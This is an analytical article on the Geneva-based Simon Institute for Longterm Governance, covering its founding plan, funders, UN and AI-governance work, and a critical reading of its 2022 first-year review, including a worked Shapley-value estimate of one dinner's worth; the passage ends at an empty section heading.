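# The Simon Institute's annual reviews of its UN and AI governance work

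## The institute, its founding plan and its published reviews

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that tries to help the United Nations and its member states deal with risks to humanity's future. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer launched it in March 2021 to work on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm worldwide, such as pandemics or nuclear war. It narrowed its work to AI in 2023, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. The institute trains and briefs diplomats and UN officials, brings them together with researchers, and comments on texts that governments are drafting, but it has no vote in UN decisions.

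An organisation of this kind can seldom point to a result that is clearly its own, so its published accounts of its work matter more as evidence than they would for a charity that can count the bed nets it hands out. These accounts are easiest to understand alongside the founders' original plan.

### Founders, name and funders

Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations and founded EA Geneva, the local effective altruism group, in 2015. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out where their money and careers can do the most good. The EA Forum is its main public discussion board, where organisations post plans and results and readers question them in the comments.

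Seifert left university in 2016 to build up the group's projects. Stauffer studied complexity science, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the use of evidence in policy, and by 2021 worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, a body at the University of Geneva. (A science-policy interface consists of the people, meetings and bodies through which researchers and policymakers exchange knowledge.) For three years before the launch, the two had led a working group at EA Geneva on "understanding and improving policymaking". Stauffer and Seifert (2021) wrote in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* that more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers had shaped the new organisation, and that most of the policy people interviewed saw a need for support. This is fairly weak evidence of demand, since officials can agree in an interview that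 help would be useful without committing to anything. The governing board was a stronger sign that outsiders took the project seriously. Its six members included Ralph Hertwig, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and Catherine Rhodes, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

The founders named the institute after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a political scientist, economist and computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Simon formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, attention and time, and so do not weigh every option. The name fits the institute's view of what goes wrong in policymaking. Its EA Funds donation page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, contrasted the institute with think tanks that supply more information, and offered to help policy networks cope with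 the information they already had.

The Simon Institute works with diplomats but reports on the EA Forum, largely because of funding. In 2021 its founders asked the forum's readers for between $113,000 and about $2 million. In *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One* (2022), the institute wrote that it hoped to find its funding and staff mainly in the effective altruism community. Much of its money came from that community. The EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* page lists $820,000 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both received by July 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* records a further grant of $1,461,194 over two years, which the foundation placed under its work on risks from advanced AI.

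The founders also gave a reason unrelated to money. Few organisations had tried to bring longtermist ideas into policymaking, so the founders wanted criticism while they could still change course, and they wanted others to be able to learn from their work. Both motives are visible in the posts. They set out the institute's assumptions, budget and doubts for forum readers, while its website addressed policymakers and carried no effective altruism branding. Each post also asked for donations, which is a reason to read the favourable claims with some care.

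### The 2021 theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its activities should lead to the result it wants. Stauffer and Seifert wrote theirs as a chain that begins with the goal and works back to the institute's daily work:

1. The goal is for civilisation to flourish over the long term.
2. For that, humanity has to foresee and reduce global catastrophic risks, and build systems that can withstand shocks.
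3. Policymaking, in national governments and in international organisations, is the most powerful means people have of deliberately coordinating around their values, so it is the means to use.
4. Policymaking needs to improve in at least four respects. Public narratives should include future generations. Institutions should take account of their interests. Policy agendas should cover tail risks, which are unlikely events with very severe consequences. And officials should make better decisions.
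5. The institute works on the decisions, in order to build the capacity for the other three improvements.

The chain is based on longtermism, the moral view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key priority. The founders deliberately put "longterm" in the institute's name. They judged that concern for future generations was already respectable in UN and EU circles, and thought an explicit name would make it harder for the organisation to drift towards projects too far from its values.

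"Better decisions" meant paying more attention to ethics, using more scientific evidence, understanding complex systems and tail risks, and handling urgency, disagreement and groupthink. The institute pursued these aims through training programmes, a Geneva network of civil servants and researchers, and research on how policy is made. For one early project, it designed a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The exercise was for officials and experts involved with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

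Stauffer and Seifert preferred to build trust before proposing reforms, so that they would be ready when a rare opening came. They argued that consensus in policymaking emerges slowly, through repeated argument among people who know one another, and that a newcomer with a bold proposal and no contacts can attract attention and then lack the staff to deal with it. They were similarly cautious about downside risk, the chance that well-meant policy work does harm.

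The link between the fourth and fifth steps is probably the weakest. An official who reasons better will pursue existing priorities more competently, and those priorities may have little to do with people born after 2100. The founders' answer, as far as the post gives one, was to combine the training with material on catastrophic risks and a network of people who already cared about them. Even so, the signs of success they set for a 24-month trial period were mostly direct results of the institute's own work, such as officials using its tools and understanding the risks better. Those are reasonable for a young organisation to measure, but they are several steps from the goal.

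The Simon Institute kept its founding plan through the first year but shifted the emphasis. By April 2022 it described itself as an intermediary between researchers and policymakers, and planned to concentrate on existential risks until at least 2025. These are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential.

### Why the UN, and why Geneva

Most longtermist policy groups in 2021 worked on national policy in the United States or Britain, with a little activity around the EU. Stauffer and Seifert saw that gap as one argument for working multilaterally, through institutions that many states share. Their main argument was economic. Lower catastrophic risk is a global public good, because everyone benefits from a prevented pandemic whether or not they helped to pay for it, and so do later generations. Each government alone therefore has too little reason to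 invest. Some of the risks, such as nuclear war, also arise between countries, and no single government can remove them.

The founders also argued, on more practical grounds, that shared institutions give states a neutral place to exchange information. They said that international norms and standards influence national policy and that diplomats posted to the UN report back to their capitals, so the institute could reach many governments through one city. They also thought that national security concerns constrained people working at the national level.

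A reader commenting under the April 2022 review doubted that the UN mattered much, pointing out that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, did not come out of a UN framework and that the Biological Weapons Convention runs on a very small budget. The objection has merit, because the public-goods argument shows that states need to coordinate, but not whether they will do so at the UN or in talks among the few most important powers. The institute had put off a full defence, saying in the review that it planned a separate post on the value of working with the UN system.

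The founders chose Geneva for both strategic reasons and convenience. The city hosts a large part of the UN, many other international organisations and the diplomatic missions of almost all countries. The founders counted more visits to policy events there each year than the city has inhabitants, about 300,000. Local foundations held some $17 billion, which the founders thought almost impossible to access from elsewhere. They had also lived in Geneva since 2014 and had contacts there.

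Stauffer and Seifert wrote that they would support similar efforts in Brussels, the centre of EU policymaking, if the institute proved its worth. Seifert, commenting on the Forum as konrad, later called expansion into EU policy sensible if the institute's growth proved sustainable. New York, where the UN has its headquarters, became the more pressing second location. The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022), an internal strategy document from that July, names a UN contact for each of five processes the institute hoped to influence. Two of the four contacts were in Geneva and two in New York, and the plan included a trip to New York that September.

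### How a UN process runs

UN processes often begin with a nonbinding document, and the one that mattered most to the institute was Our Common Agenda, a report of proposals for renewing international cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres published it in September 2021 after the General Assembly asked him for a vision of the future, as Devex reported. In its July 2022 plan, the institute counted 15 of the report's 69 proposals as relevant to its aims.

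Governments then decide what to do with the ideas. In this case the Assembly passed a resolution that let Guterres proceed and called for consultations with member states. Some proposals go no further, while others get a negotiating track and a deadline. One of the report's proposals was a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that also came to cover AI. Guterres suggested that governments, companies and civil society prepare it together for a Summit of the Future, and the Assembly later set the summit for 22 and 23 September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. The institute had expected the summit to take place a year earlier.

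Delegations revise a draft repeatedly, adding, weakening and deleting phrases until all or nearly all of them can accept the text. Outside groups can submit comments and brief delegates, and the institute responded to successive drafts of the Compact during 2024. Member states adopted the Compact at the summit. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, says consensus was difficult to reach and describes "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fits with the UN's existing work.

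Implementation, the last stage, needs money, staff and sometimes new bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two AI bodies that the Compact had called for: a Scientific Panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026 and brought together all 193 member states. This was nearly five years after Our Common Agenda, so a review written in April 2022 could describe contributions to the opening stage of such a process but not its outcome.

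In its July 2022 plan, the Simon Institute warned that some UN agencies are independent of the Secretary-General and might see proposed new bodies as competitors, and that no country had yet clearly championed the agenda. It also recalled that in 2013 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, published a report on solidarity with future generations, but member states were busy preparing the Sustainable Development Goals and paid it little attention. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government similarly concluded that the effect of Our Common Agenda would depend on whether member states took up its proposals and put them into practice.

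### The published reviews

The EA Forum has one review by the institute of its own work. There are also two related planning documents, one earlier than the review and one later.

| Document | Date | Author | Kind | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* | 29 March 2021 | Stauffer and Seifert | Founding plan | Trial period to March 2023 |
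| *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One* | 7 April 2022 | Simon Institute, posted by Seifert | Review | First twelve months, with plans for the next two years |
| *SI OCA Plan*, version 2 | July 2022 | Simon Institute | Plan | Work due by mid-2023 |

Neither the Forum's page on the institute nor the list of posts from Seifert's account, konrad, includes a review of the rest of 2022 or of any year from 2023 to 2025. The institute may have published such reviews elsewhere.

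The institute intended to write more. In the April 2022 review it promised a more systematic impact assessment for the third quarter of that year, and an evaluation of its work on Our Common Agenda after the Summit of the Future. The July plan lists an "impact and cost evaluation" among its internal deliverables, so some of this assessment may have been for the institute's own use. Seifert's later comments on the Forum suggest another reason for the institute's silence there. Once it had secured about two years of funding, he referred a critic to its blog for news of its work, adding that the blog was incomplete and written for a UN audience.

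## What the first-year review counted and claimed

In the twelve months before April 2022, the Simon Institute had one full-time worker, Seifert, and at most 60% of Stauffer's time. The totals in its review are high for a team that small. It reported 18 events with 504 attendees, 14 texts and three new event formats. It had also built a database of 270 key contacts, accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance, and given career advice in about 33 calls to people referred by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and other effective altruism groups.

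### What the numbers cover

The institute listed most of this work in an appendix. Ten of the 18 events were talks. Half of those were for effective altruism groups or researchers close to the movement, and no UN body or diplomatic mission hosted any of them. Only about five of the other eight events were clearly for officials or diplomats. One of these, on information overload in decision-making, drew 80 people and had speakers from the European Commission and the World Health Organization. Attendees rated it good or excellent.

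Only one of the three new formats, a workshop for researchers and policy staff, ran as designed. The institute had prepared a two-day course on the UN for researchers at Trajan House, an effective altruism office in Oxford, but COVID-19 reduced it to a two-hour online session. The institute had also developed the pandemic exercise mentioned in the founding plan, but reported no completed run with officials.

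The texts were similarly mixed. The appendix lists three publications, three papers sent to journals and seven blog posts, one of which announced the institute's launch. That makes 13, so the stated total of 14 is probably approximate.

These counts are decent evidence that two people with little money could organise events and get others to attend, which was uncertain for a new organisation in 2021. They are much weaker evidence of influence. The 504 attendees may include some people more than once, and the institute did not say how many of its 270 contacts it had met or what the 66 network members did after joining. There is also nothing to compare the figures with, because the founders had set no numerical targets and the institute published no review of its second year. The institute relied mainly on two cases to argue that its work had made a difference.

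### The workshop with Cambridge

Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was already trying to build a science-policy interface for global catastrophic risks when she asked the institute to help design a series of workshops. This led to a two-day online meeting of about 30 people, half of them existential risk researchers and half working on risk management in international organisations.

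According to the Simon Institute, Rios Rojas called its brainstorming, framing and facilitation instrumental, and participants said they were surprised by the opportunities the workshop had opened up. Some talked about moving their careers towards neglected catastrophic risks. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council expressed interest in understanding such risks better.

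An expression of interest commits an organisation to very little, but UNDRR later co-authored a report with the institute on hazards that can escalate, according to Digital Watch. The workshop may have helped to start that relationship, although the institute was also active in UNDRR's field in other ways. For example, the Swiss government had invited Stauffer to be a youth delegate on disaster risk reduction.

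It is harder to say how much of the workshop's value came from the institute. The institute's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Rios Rojas had the project, the researchers and the purpose before she contacted the institute in Geneva, so some version of the workshop would probably have happened anyway. Her testimony suggests that it would have been worse, but does not show how much worse.

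### What was the dinner worth?

The institute said it had tried to estimate its counterfactual impact throughout, and described the results as "at best, educated guesses". Only one of the estimates is in dollars. In November 2021 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva, and the biosecurity group of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, asked for help with its visit. The Simon Institute gave practical advice and arranged lunches and dinners where the researchers could meet diplomats. The most important of these was a dinner with senior figures from national delegations and international organisations.

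A grantmaker who funds longtermist work on biosecurity told the institute that they would have paid about $50,000 for that dinner. It cost the institute between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time. By that valuation, the dinner was worth 7.1 to 8.3 times what it cost.

That ratio attributes all of the value to the institute. The institute itself claimed only that, without its help, the Oxford group would have been "less likely" to get a close look at international diplomacy and "unlikely" to meet key people in such a candid setting. Some of the value might have arisen anyway, since the researchers were coming to Geneva regardless and could have approached delegates themselves.

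The remaining value also has to be divided between the institute and its partners. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who had evaluated other longtermist organisations and grants, commented under the review that he was unsure of both the institute's counterfactual value and its Shapley value, because it had mostly worked in collaborations. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the worth of a joint project by giving each partner the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the partners could have joined.

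Invented figures show how the two measures differ. Suppose the Oxford group alone could have made contacts worth $20,000, the institute alone could have achieved nothing, and together they produced the full $50,000. The institute's counterfactual impact is then $30,000 and the group's is $50,000. Together these add up to $80,000, which is more than the $50,000 the dinner produced.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each party adds over the possible orders of joining. The institute adds nothing if it joins first and $30,000 if it joins second, so its share is $15,000. The group adds $20,000 if it joins first and $50,000 if it joins second, so its share is $35,000. The two shares add up to $50,000. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about what the group could have done alone, with the dinner's cost set at $6,500.

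| Value the Oxford group could have produced alone | Institute's counterfactual impact | Ratio to cost | Institute's Shapley value | Ratio to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | 7.7 | $25,000 | 3.8 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 4.6 | $15,000 | 2.3 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 1.5 | $5,000 | 0.8 |

The dinner still covers its cost after most of these adjustments, as long as the institute deserves credit for at least about 13% of the $50,000. The grantmaker may also have already subtracted what would have happened anyway before naming a price, in which case the table discounts for it twice. But the cost figure leaves out the researchers' time and travel, which should be counted if the institute claims the whole benefit.

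The $50,000 figure is less reliable because it came from one anonymous person, who named the amount after the event and did not have to pay it. The institute also picked the dinner as a highlight of its year, so the same ratio is unlikely to hold for the other 17 events.

The grantmaker's price, even if accurate, valued contacts and frank conversation, not policy change. The hope was presumably that these would eventually help reduce biological risks. For that to happen, the researchers would have to use what they had learned, delegates would have to act on it, and governments would have to agree to something they would otherwise have refused. A funder can reasonably pay for the contacts and conversation, but the price is then a forecast about those later steps, made by someone who already shared the institute's priorities. The institute wrote that the insights and contacts had already been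 useful to other projects, but it did not name the projects and reported no change in any delegation's position.

### Sempere's complaint about the reporting

Sempere also found the opening sections "fake-ish". He thought the review resembled the work of a more mature organisation, and that a team of one to three people would have done better to emphasise its experiments and its ability to change course. He asked whether the workshop series would have happened without the institute, and what percentage of the series' value was due to the institute. The institute had written that the Oxford researchers were "less likely" to gain access without it, and he asked how much less likely.

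Sempere also objected to the claim that the institute's work had earned it "mandates" from UN institutions and the Swiss government. The word suggests a formal assignment, and the institute did not define it. He first suspected that the mandates came without money. He withdrew that suspicion when he found a Swiss grant agreement further down, but still wondered whether the grant and the mandate were the same thing. The institute also wrote in the review that the UN Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute to Our Common Agenda, which may be all that "mandates" meant for the UN. Such an invitation is worth reporting, but it is much less than a mandate in the UN's usual sense, a task that member states assign.

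Perhaps his most damaging remark was that he had a "vague feeling" of not knowing how the founders spent most of their hours. It was one of several specific objections he wrote down as he read, and he warned that later passages answered some of them. He asked whether the founders were building relationships with busy bureaucrats and making recommendations to them. But the institute had decided against making its own policy recommendations and worked with subject experts instead. The review had played down in-house recommendations just before the sentence that prompted his question, yet a careful and fairly sympathetic reader was still unsure of a central feature of the strategy at that point. This gives some support to his complaint about the wording.

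Sempere considered the institute's work on Our Common Agenda and with the Swiss government "fairly to very exciting", depending on the details, and he thought a grant made sense as a bet with a small chance of a large benefit. He wanted the institute to estimate that benefit. As an example, he sketched a model in which the institute influences Our Common Agenda, which influences the next set of development goals, which influence foreign aid. He guessed that his model was wrong and asked the founders for a better one.

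Seifert had invited the criticism but replied briefly. He thanked Sempere and wrote that he had meant to respond in depth, but that doing so was "continuously not the best use of time". He added that the feedback was shaping how the institute communicated with effective altruists, but he did not answer the questions about credit.

Sempere later reread his comment and partly regretted it. He did not think he had been "exactly wrong", but he felt he had shown too little respect for the difficulty of running an organisation, and called the bar he had set "in some sense inhuman". He would now give such feedback in private. His regrets concern his tone and the standard he had demanded, and do not invalidate his questions. A full model of the institute's influence on foreign aid would have been a lot to ask of two people, but they could have asked Rios Rojas in one email what she would have done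 without them.

### The 24-month test

In the launch post of March 2021, the founders, Stauffer and Seifert, gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to produce first signs of impact, and named five they expected to see within a year and a half. The governing board would then decide whether they had succeeded. Seifert explained in the comments that the board had full power to decide whether the institute continued. Ralph Hertwig, a board member, described its job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases".

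Three months after the launch, Sempere (2021) argued in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that a commitment of this kind suits a young organisation with uncertain prospects. He calls his section on the institute "brief and cursory", and most of it would apply to any new group. He supposed that a few new organisations achieve a great deal and most achieve little, so funders should support many at first and drop most after about two years, once there is enough information to tell them apart. He therefore tentatively favoured funding the institute for its first two years and seeing how it fared. He also noted that investors in start-ups can look at revenue and user growth, while longtermist funders have only uncertain proxies, so two years may not provide enough information to tell organisations apart.

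The April 2022 review came out halfway through the trial, and the evidence in it for the five signs is uneven.

**Policymakers use the institute's insights and tools in their work.** The review gives no clear example of this. The institute was discussing the practical implications of one of its papers with the Swiss government, and the UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had invited it to run table-top exercises. These are signs of demand for the tools, but officials had not yet used them.

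**Policymakers better understand catastrophic risks and longtermism.** The institute's evidence included the reactions of workshop participants and interest from UNDRR. It had also brought Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram to speak on biological risks at an expert meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's support staff welcomed the talk as a way to make the subject more visible, but COVID-19 restrictions kept attendance low. The institute published no test of what anyone had learned.

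**Longtermists better understand international policymaking.** The evidence for this claim is better. The Oxford biosecurity group had observed a treaty meeting firsthand, and the founders had discussed policy engagement with researchers in Cambridge. The founders also presented their work to more than 15 people at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose then director, Hilary Greaves, told them she would help clarify concepts of existential risk for policy use. The institute could reach these people easily because they already shared its concerns.

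**Individuals improve their career plans.** The institute gave three examples from its roughly 33 calls. One person stayed at a major French think tank, another chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics, and a research consultant made their work more relevant to policy. Whether these were improvements depends on what the three go on to do, and the institute expected most of the value to appear only after some years.

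**The research passes academic peer review.** The institute met this criterion when the journal *Complexity* accepted a paper on computational models of policymaking after major revisions, but *Futures* and *Government Information Quarterly* each rejected a paper. In the main text of the review, the institute said the paper rejected by *Futures* had received "great interest and positive feedback", and it mentioned the rejection only in the appendix.

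The clearest success, an accepted paper, is also the furthest from policy, since the institute wrote that the paper was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers. Confirming the others would require measurements that the review does not contain. Seifert admitted in 2021 that the metrics were fuzzy because the institute still lacked baselines (records of what officials knew and did beforehand). He planned to establish them by the end of September 2021 and then collect data for a year. Results would have been due around September 2022, in the quarter for which the institute later promised its systematic impact assessment.

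The EA Forum's list of posts under the institute's name includes neither that assessment nor a verdict from the board. The board may have given its verdict in private. A published one would have needed careful reading, because several board members knew the work well but also had a stake in it. Catherine Rhodes ran the Cambridge centre that co-organised the workshop. Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which employed Stauffer and was a partner on the pandemic exercise. Igor Linkov led the institute's project for the Swiss government.

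The board was due to decide in March 2023 whether to close the institute. It evidently kept it open, since the profile by Digital Watch confirms that the institute was still operating in 2025. That is weak evidence that the five signs had appeared, because the institute already had its two large grants by July 2022, and any board would have needed a strong reason to shut down an organisation so recently funded.

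## The lessons the institute drew about working with the UN

In its April 2022 review, halfway through the trial period, the Simon Institute listed seven lessons from its first year of practice. Three describe difficulties with fundraising, in-person events and communication. The other four are closer to claims of success, such as the claim that international policy work is possible "with low downside risks". Because the post asks for donations, the difficulties are easier to believe than the successes, although a shortage of funds is also a convenient explanation for work left undone.

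### Access to officials

The institute had designed its training as intensive in-person sessions, but its main UN events in 2021 moved online because of COVID-19. These included its events at the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals. The online slots were too short for the institute's formats. At the Forum, a planned two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk became a session on evidence-based decision-making. The institute's only major in-person events at UN meetings that year were Lalitha Sundaram's talk and the dinner for the Oxford biosecurity researchers.

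Little of this shows what working with the UN is like in ordinary times. The pandemic exercise was more instructive because two of the obstacles to running it were unrelated to COVID-19. It took three hours, which is a lot to ask of a busy diplomat, and many diplomats would have needed security clearance to take part. Sempere asked in the comments why clearance was necessary and got no answer. Perhaps officials could not have discussed a simulated outbreak without referring to their governments' real plans.

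The institute concluded that it would have to enter officials' "vetted spaces" instead of inviting them into its own. It acknowledged that these spaces are more often national than international, which is a problem for an organisation that chose the UN over national capitals. It proposed starting with the diplomatic missions in Geneva and existing training programmes.

The rule is sensible, though a single exercise that never ran with officials is a narrow basis for it. The founders had already partly adopted it. In the launch post, Stauffer and Seifert planned to run their training with the UN's training institute and the Swiss mission. The institute's later work is also consistent with the rule. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of AI briefings for missions in Geneva and courses for missions in New York, in English and French. These were easier to arrange than the exercise would have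 been, since a briefing requires less of a diplomat than a simulation does, and governments were by then negotiating about AI and could use the briefings.

The institute also found that "many doors are open" to those who make themselves useful. It said that organisations working on Our Common Agenda had approached it first, and credited its workshops and publications for this. But the Swiss government's proposal to collaborate on international law came through members of the institute's board, so at least one opportunity was due to people the founders already knew.

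### Framing existential risk

Disarmament bodies at the UN talk about security, while other parts of the UN talk about development, sustainability or human rights. The institute found that it had to adapt its language to each, and that the language of existential risk research suited few of them. Talk of human extinction often put off optimistic officials, who wanted to concentrate on progress. Others disliked the proposed solutions, which they thought relied too much on a techno-utopian outlook and were hard to reconcile with living within the planet's limits.

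Some officials also asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so many current events already seemed dangerous. The standard answer is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion deaths has the same expected number of deaths as ten million certain deaths, so an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more attention than a current problem. The institute took the question as a sign that many officials understood the distribution of risks even less well than it had expected.

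That may be true of some officials, but others may understand the arithmetic and still disagree. Estimates of the probability of extreme catastrophes are highly uncertain, and a diplomat whose government wants results on debt or drought has good reason to put those first. This affects what the institute should do, because training can correct a misunderstanding but will not change a diplomat's instructions.

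Shared experience seemed to help the institute more than argument did. It called COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, with its nuclear risks, "a blessing in disguise", because officials everywhere knew of both and could imagine something worse. The institute could also cite Our Common Agenda, a UN text that already used the term "existential risk". It credited the term's inclusion to the philosopher Toby Ord and staff at two research organisations, who had personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office.

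The institute based these lessons on conversations, the year's events and 28 interviews with experts about the obstacles to better risk management. This evidence is enough to identify common objections but not to establish which wording works better. The institute planned at least two message-testing studies to compare how people respond to different phrasings of the same idea. Its later work suggests it took the lesson seriously. It wrote with the UN's disaster risk office about "hazards with escalation potential", a phrase in that office's own vocabulary. Yet Digital Watch credits the institute with the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, so the blunter term "existential risk" was evidently usable in some settings.

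The institute admitted that using different framings for different audiences could cause confusion. It thought confusion was less likely if it also helped each audience understand the other's context, and it planned to be open with everyone about its choices. Its separate messages to policymakers and to effective altruists in 2021 were an early example of the problem.

A later example carries more political risk. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma events page for a gathering in San Francisco before September 2025, describes the institute as respected among diplomats for its "neutral facilitation". Further down, in a passage partly in the institute's own voice, the page argues that the West needs both export controls and more active American diplomacy to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check". The page also states the aim of a UN scientific panel supported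 by both the United States and China.

These positions are compatible, and the argument is mainly for talking to China more, but a Chinese delegate who read the page could still reasonably wonder how neutral the institute was. Because the institute depends on the trust of rival governments, the risk that one of them reads what it tells the other is more serious than the risk of confusing audiences, which was the worry in 2022.

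### Facilitation, research and recommendations

The institute concluded that its comparative advantage was bringing researchers and policymakers together. Researchers were keen for help turning their work into policy, and groups that focus on a single country, such as Pour Demain in Switzerland, were coordinating their international activities with the institute. It had also received more than 50 inquiries about thesis supervision, research internships and careers. Most of this demand came from researchers and people who wanted to enter the field. The institute had less evidence of demand from officials, apart from the invitations and approaches already described.

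Research had gone less smoothly. While revising their papers, the founders realised that an editor and experienced research staff would have saved them a lot of time. They decided to write practical reference pieces instead of academic articles, and judged that blog posts, talks and interviews were cheaper and plausibly better at spreading ideas. They would build a research team only if they found a highly qualified person to lead it and received more than twice the funding they thought they could use, which they put at about $4 million until 2025. This is a reasonable way for two people to ration their time, but it doesn't show that facilitation achieves more than research, since the institute had not measured the effect of either on policy.

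The institute decided at its launch to make no policy recommendations of its own because its founders were wary of early publicity. Michael Aird, who had read a draft of the launch post, questioned this reasoning in the comments. To him, the founders seemed to be choosing between public campaigns and building capacity, when they could also work out which recommendations to make, or quietly put specific proposals to a few key officials. He also wondered whether anyone had studied past cases to see which approach worked best.

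Seifert replied that insider strategies, in which advocates work directly within policy networks, looked more promising than public campaigns. He cited research, much of it from the United States, which found that advocates' performance correlates with their connections and knowledge of institutions, but that a campaign's success does not correlate with its budget. He added that the comparison deserved more scrutiny. Causation could partly run the other way, because successful advocates acquire connections as they go, and findings about lobbying in Washington may not apply to diplomacy among 193 governments.

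Aird then raised climate activism and the civil rights movement, where public pressure seemed to have created openings for reform. Seifert argued that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He said policymakers under pressure do whatever looks best at that moment, so pressure is useful only once someone has worked out a proposal that needs a final push. This fits the institute's situation fairly well, since international civil servants have no voters and longtermists had few finished proposals. But Aird pointed out that national delegates answer to governments, which answer to voters, so public opinion can reach the UN indirectly.

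The restriction applied only to telling governments which treaty or institution to adopt. Seifert explained that the institute would do targeted advocacy from the start, but in general terms, arguing that governments neglect catastrophic threats and undervalue the long-term future.

The Simon Institute gave a further reason for holding back in its review. Longtermist organisations agreed that sound policy ideas were scarce, particularly at the international level, and the institute wanted to build the capacity to promote such ideas once experts had vetted them. This argument supports caution, but it also exposes a weakness in a strategy based on facilitation. Someone has to develop the missing proposals, and better introductions between researchers and diplomats will not be enough. Sempere suggested that the institute could at least commission the research it wanted, or describe it for others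 to take up.

The institute eventually revised both choices. It made recommendations under its own name in *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a submission to the UN. By 2025, Digital Watch was reporting "in-depth research" by the institute's staff on how to design the UN's new AI bodies.

### Explaining the work

The institute wrote that communication had "traded off against generating results". It had produced interviews, events and papers but had done little to publicise them beyond their immediate audience, and it had not published a post on the EA Forum since its launch. Seifert had shared several links in comments on the launch post, where few people would have seen them. The institute concluded that its work was nearly invisible to the community it hoped would fund it.

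The institute's second explanation was that its theory of change is hard to follow for people who don't know Geneva, and it promised to publish more detail on its models during 2022. Existential risk researchers also found some of its framings not technical enough, while officials found others too theoretical.

Sempere could not tell whether the founders' thinking was unclear or just expressed in unfamiliar language. His unfamiliarity with Geneva explains only part of this difficulty. He was also unable to find out how a director spends the week, which a reader could understand without knowing how the UN works.

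The shortage of publicity also made it harder for outsiders to notice the institute's mistakes. In the launch post, Stauffer and Seifert had promised to go "the extra mile in communicating and documenting our work" and had listed this among their precautions against doing harm. A year later, the institute reported that it usually could not go the extra mile to promote what it had made, though promoting work is different from documenting it.

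### Downside risk

The founders took the risk of doing harm seriously from the beginning. Besides transparency and the restriction on recommendations, they planned to work with small groups through personal contacts, attach their projects to those of established institutions, and develop their strategy with other longtermists. They left effective altruism out of their branding to avoid damaging reputations, causing political controversy or interfering with the movement's other activities. Seifert gave the announcement as an example of this caution. They published it on the EA Forum because an article in a big newspaper would have brought more reactions than two people could handle, and because mistakes on the forum would do less harm.

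Funders were still worried. The institute understood their main concern to be that it had ambitious, public plans but a short record of careful policy engagement. Funders also feared that if things went wrong, an organisation would be harder to close than a project run by two individuals, and they lacked the time to vet everyone involved.

In the review, the Simon Institute answered that it was probably not causing harm. It named the ways in which it could do so:

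- It could confuse important concepts through bad framing, put off allies, or direct their efforts to opportunities of little value.
- It could lack the staff to handle public relations in an unexpected crisis.
- It could take up so much space that it discouraged other longtermists from working on international policy.

The institute relied on its own assessment and the feedback it had received. Longtermists with experience of international policy had reported that the work was not particularly risky, and the institute found that people who worried more tended to know less about the UN. The experienced group's view deserves some weight, because people who have watched negotiations know better than outsiders what damages a newcomer's standing.

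But people who have chosen to work on international policy are also more likely to think it worth the risk, and those quoted here shared the institute's aims. Officials who attended one session and did not come back would be more informative, but the institute reported no feedback from them. Such people seldom volunteer it, since a diplomat who finds a briefing on human extinction eccentric will probably just decline the next invitation.

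The year's activity was also too limited to test funders' worry properly. Much of it took place online or before friendly audiences, whereas funders had feared what would happen when the institute carried out its larger plans. Some of the harms would also take years to appear. The institute did report a mild version of one of them, writing that talk of existential risk often puts off policymakers, but it did not say that its own events had done so.

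The institute planned to become the organisation that gathers information, tracks opportunities and prompts action for longtermists working on international policy. Someone may need to do that job, but the plan made another of the listed harms more likely, because an organisation in that role could easily crowd out others.

The institute added that its lack of money plausibly made its work riskier, because it had no spare staff for a crisis. That is true, but a larger budget would also have paid for more events and contacts, which would have created more chances to make mistakes. The evidence supports only the conclusion that nobody had reported serious harm from a year of small, careful work, which is weaker than the institute's claim that one *can* engage in international policy at low risk.

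### Money in the first year

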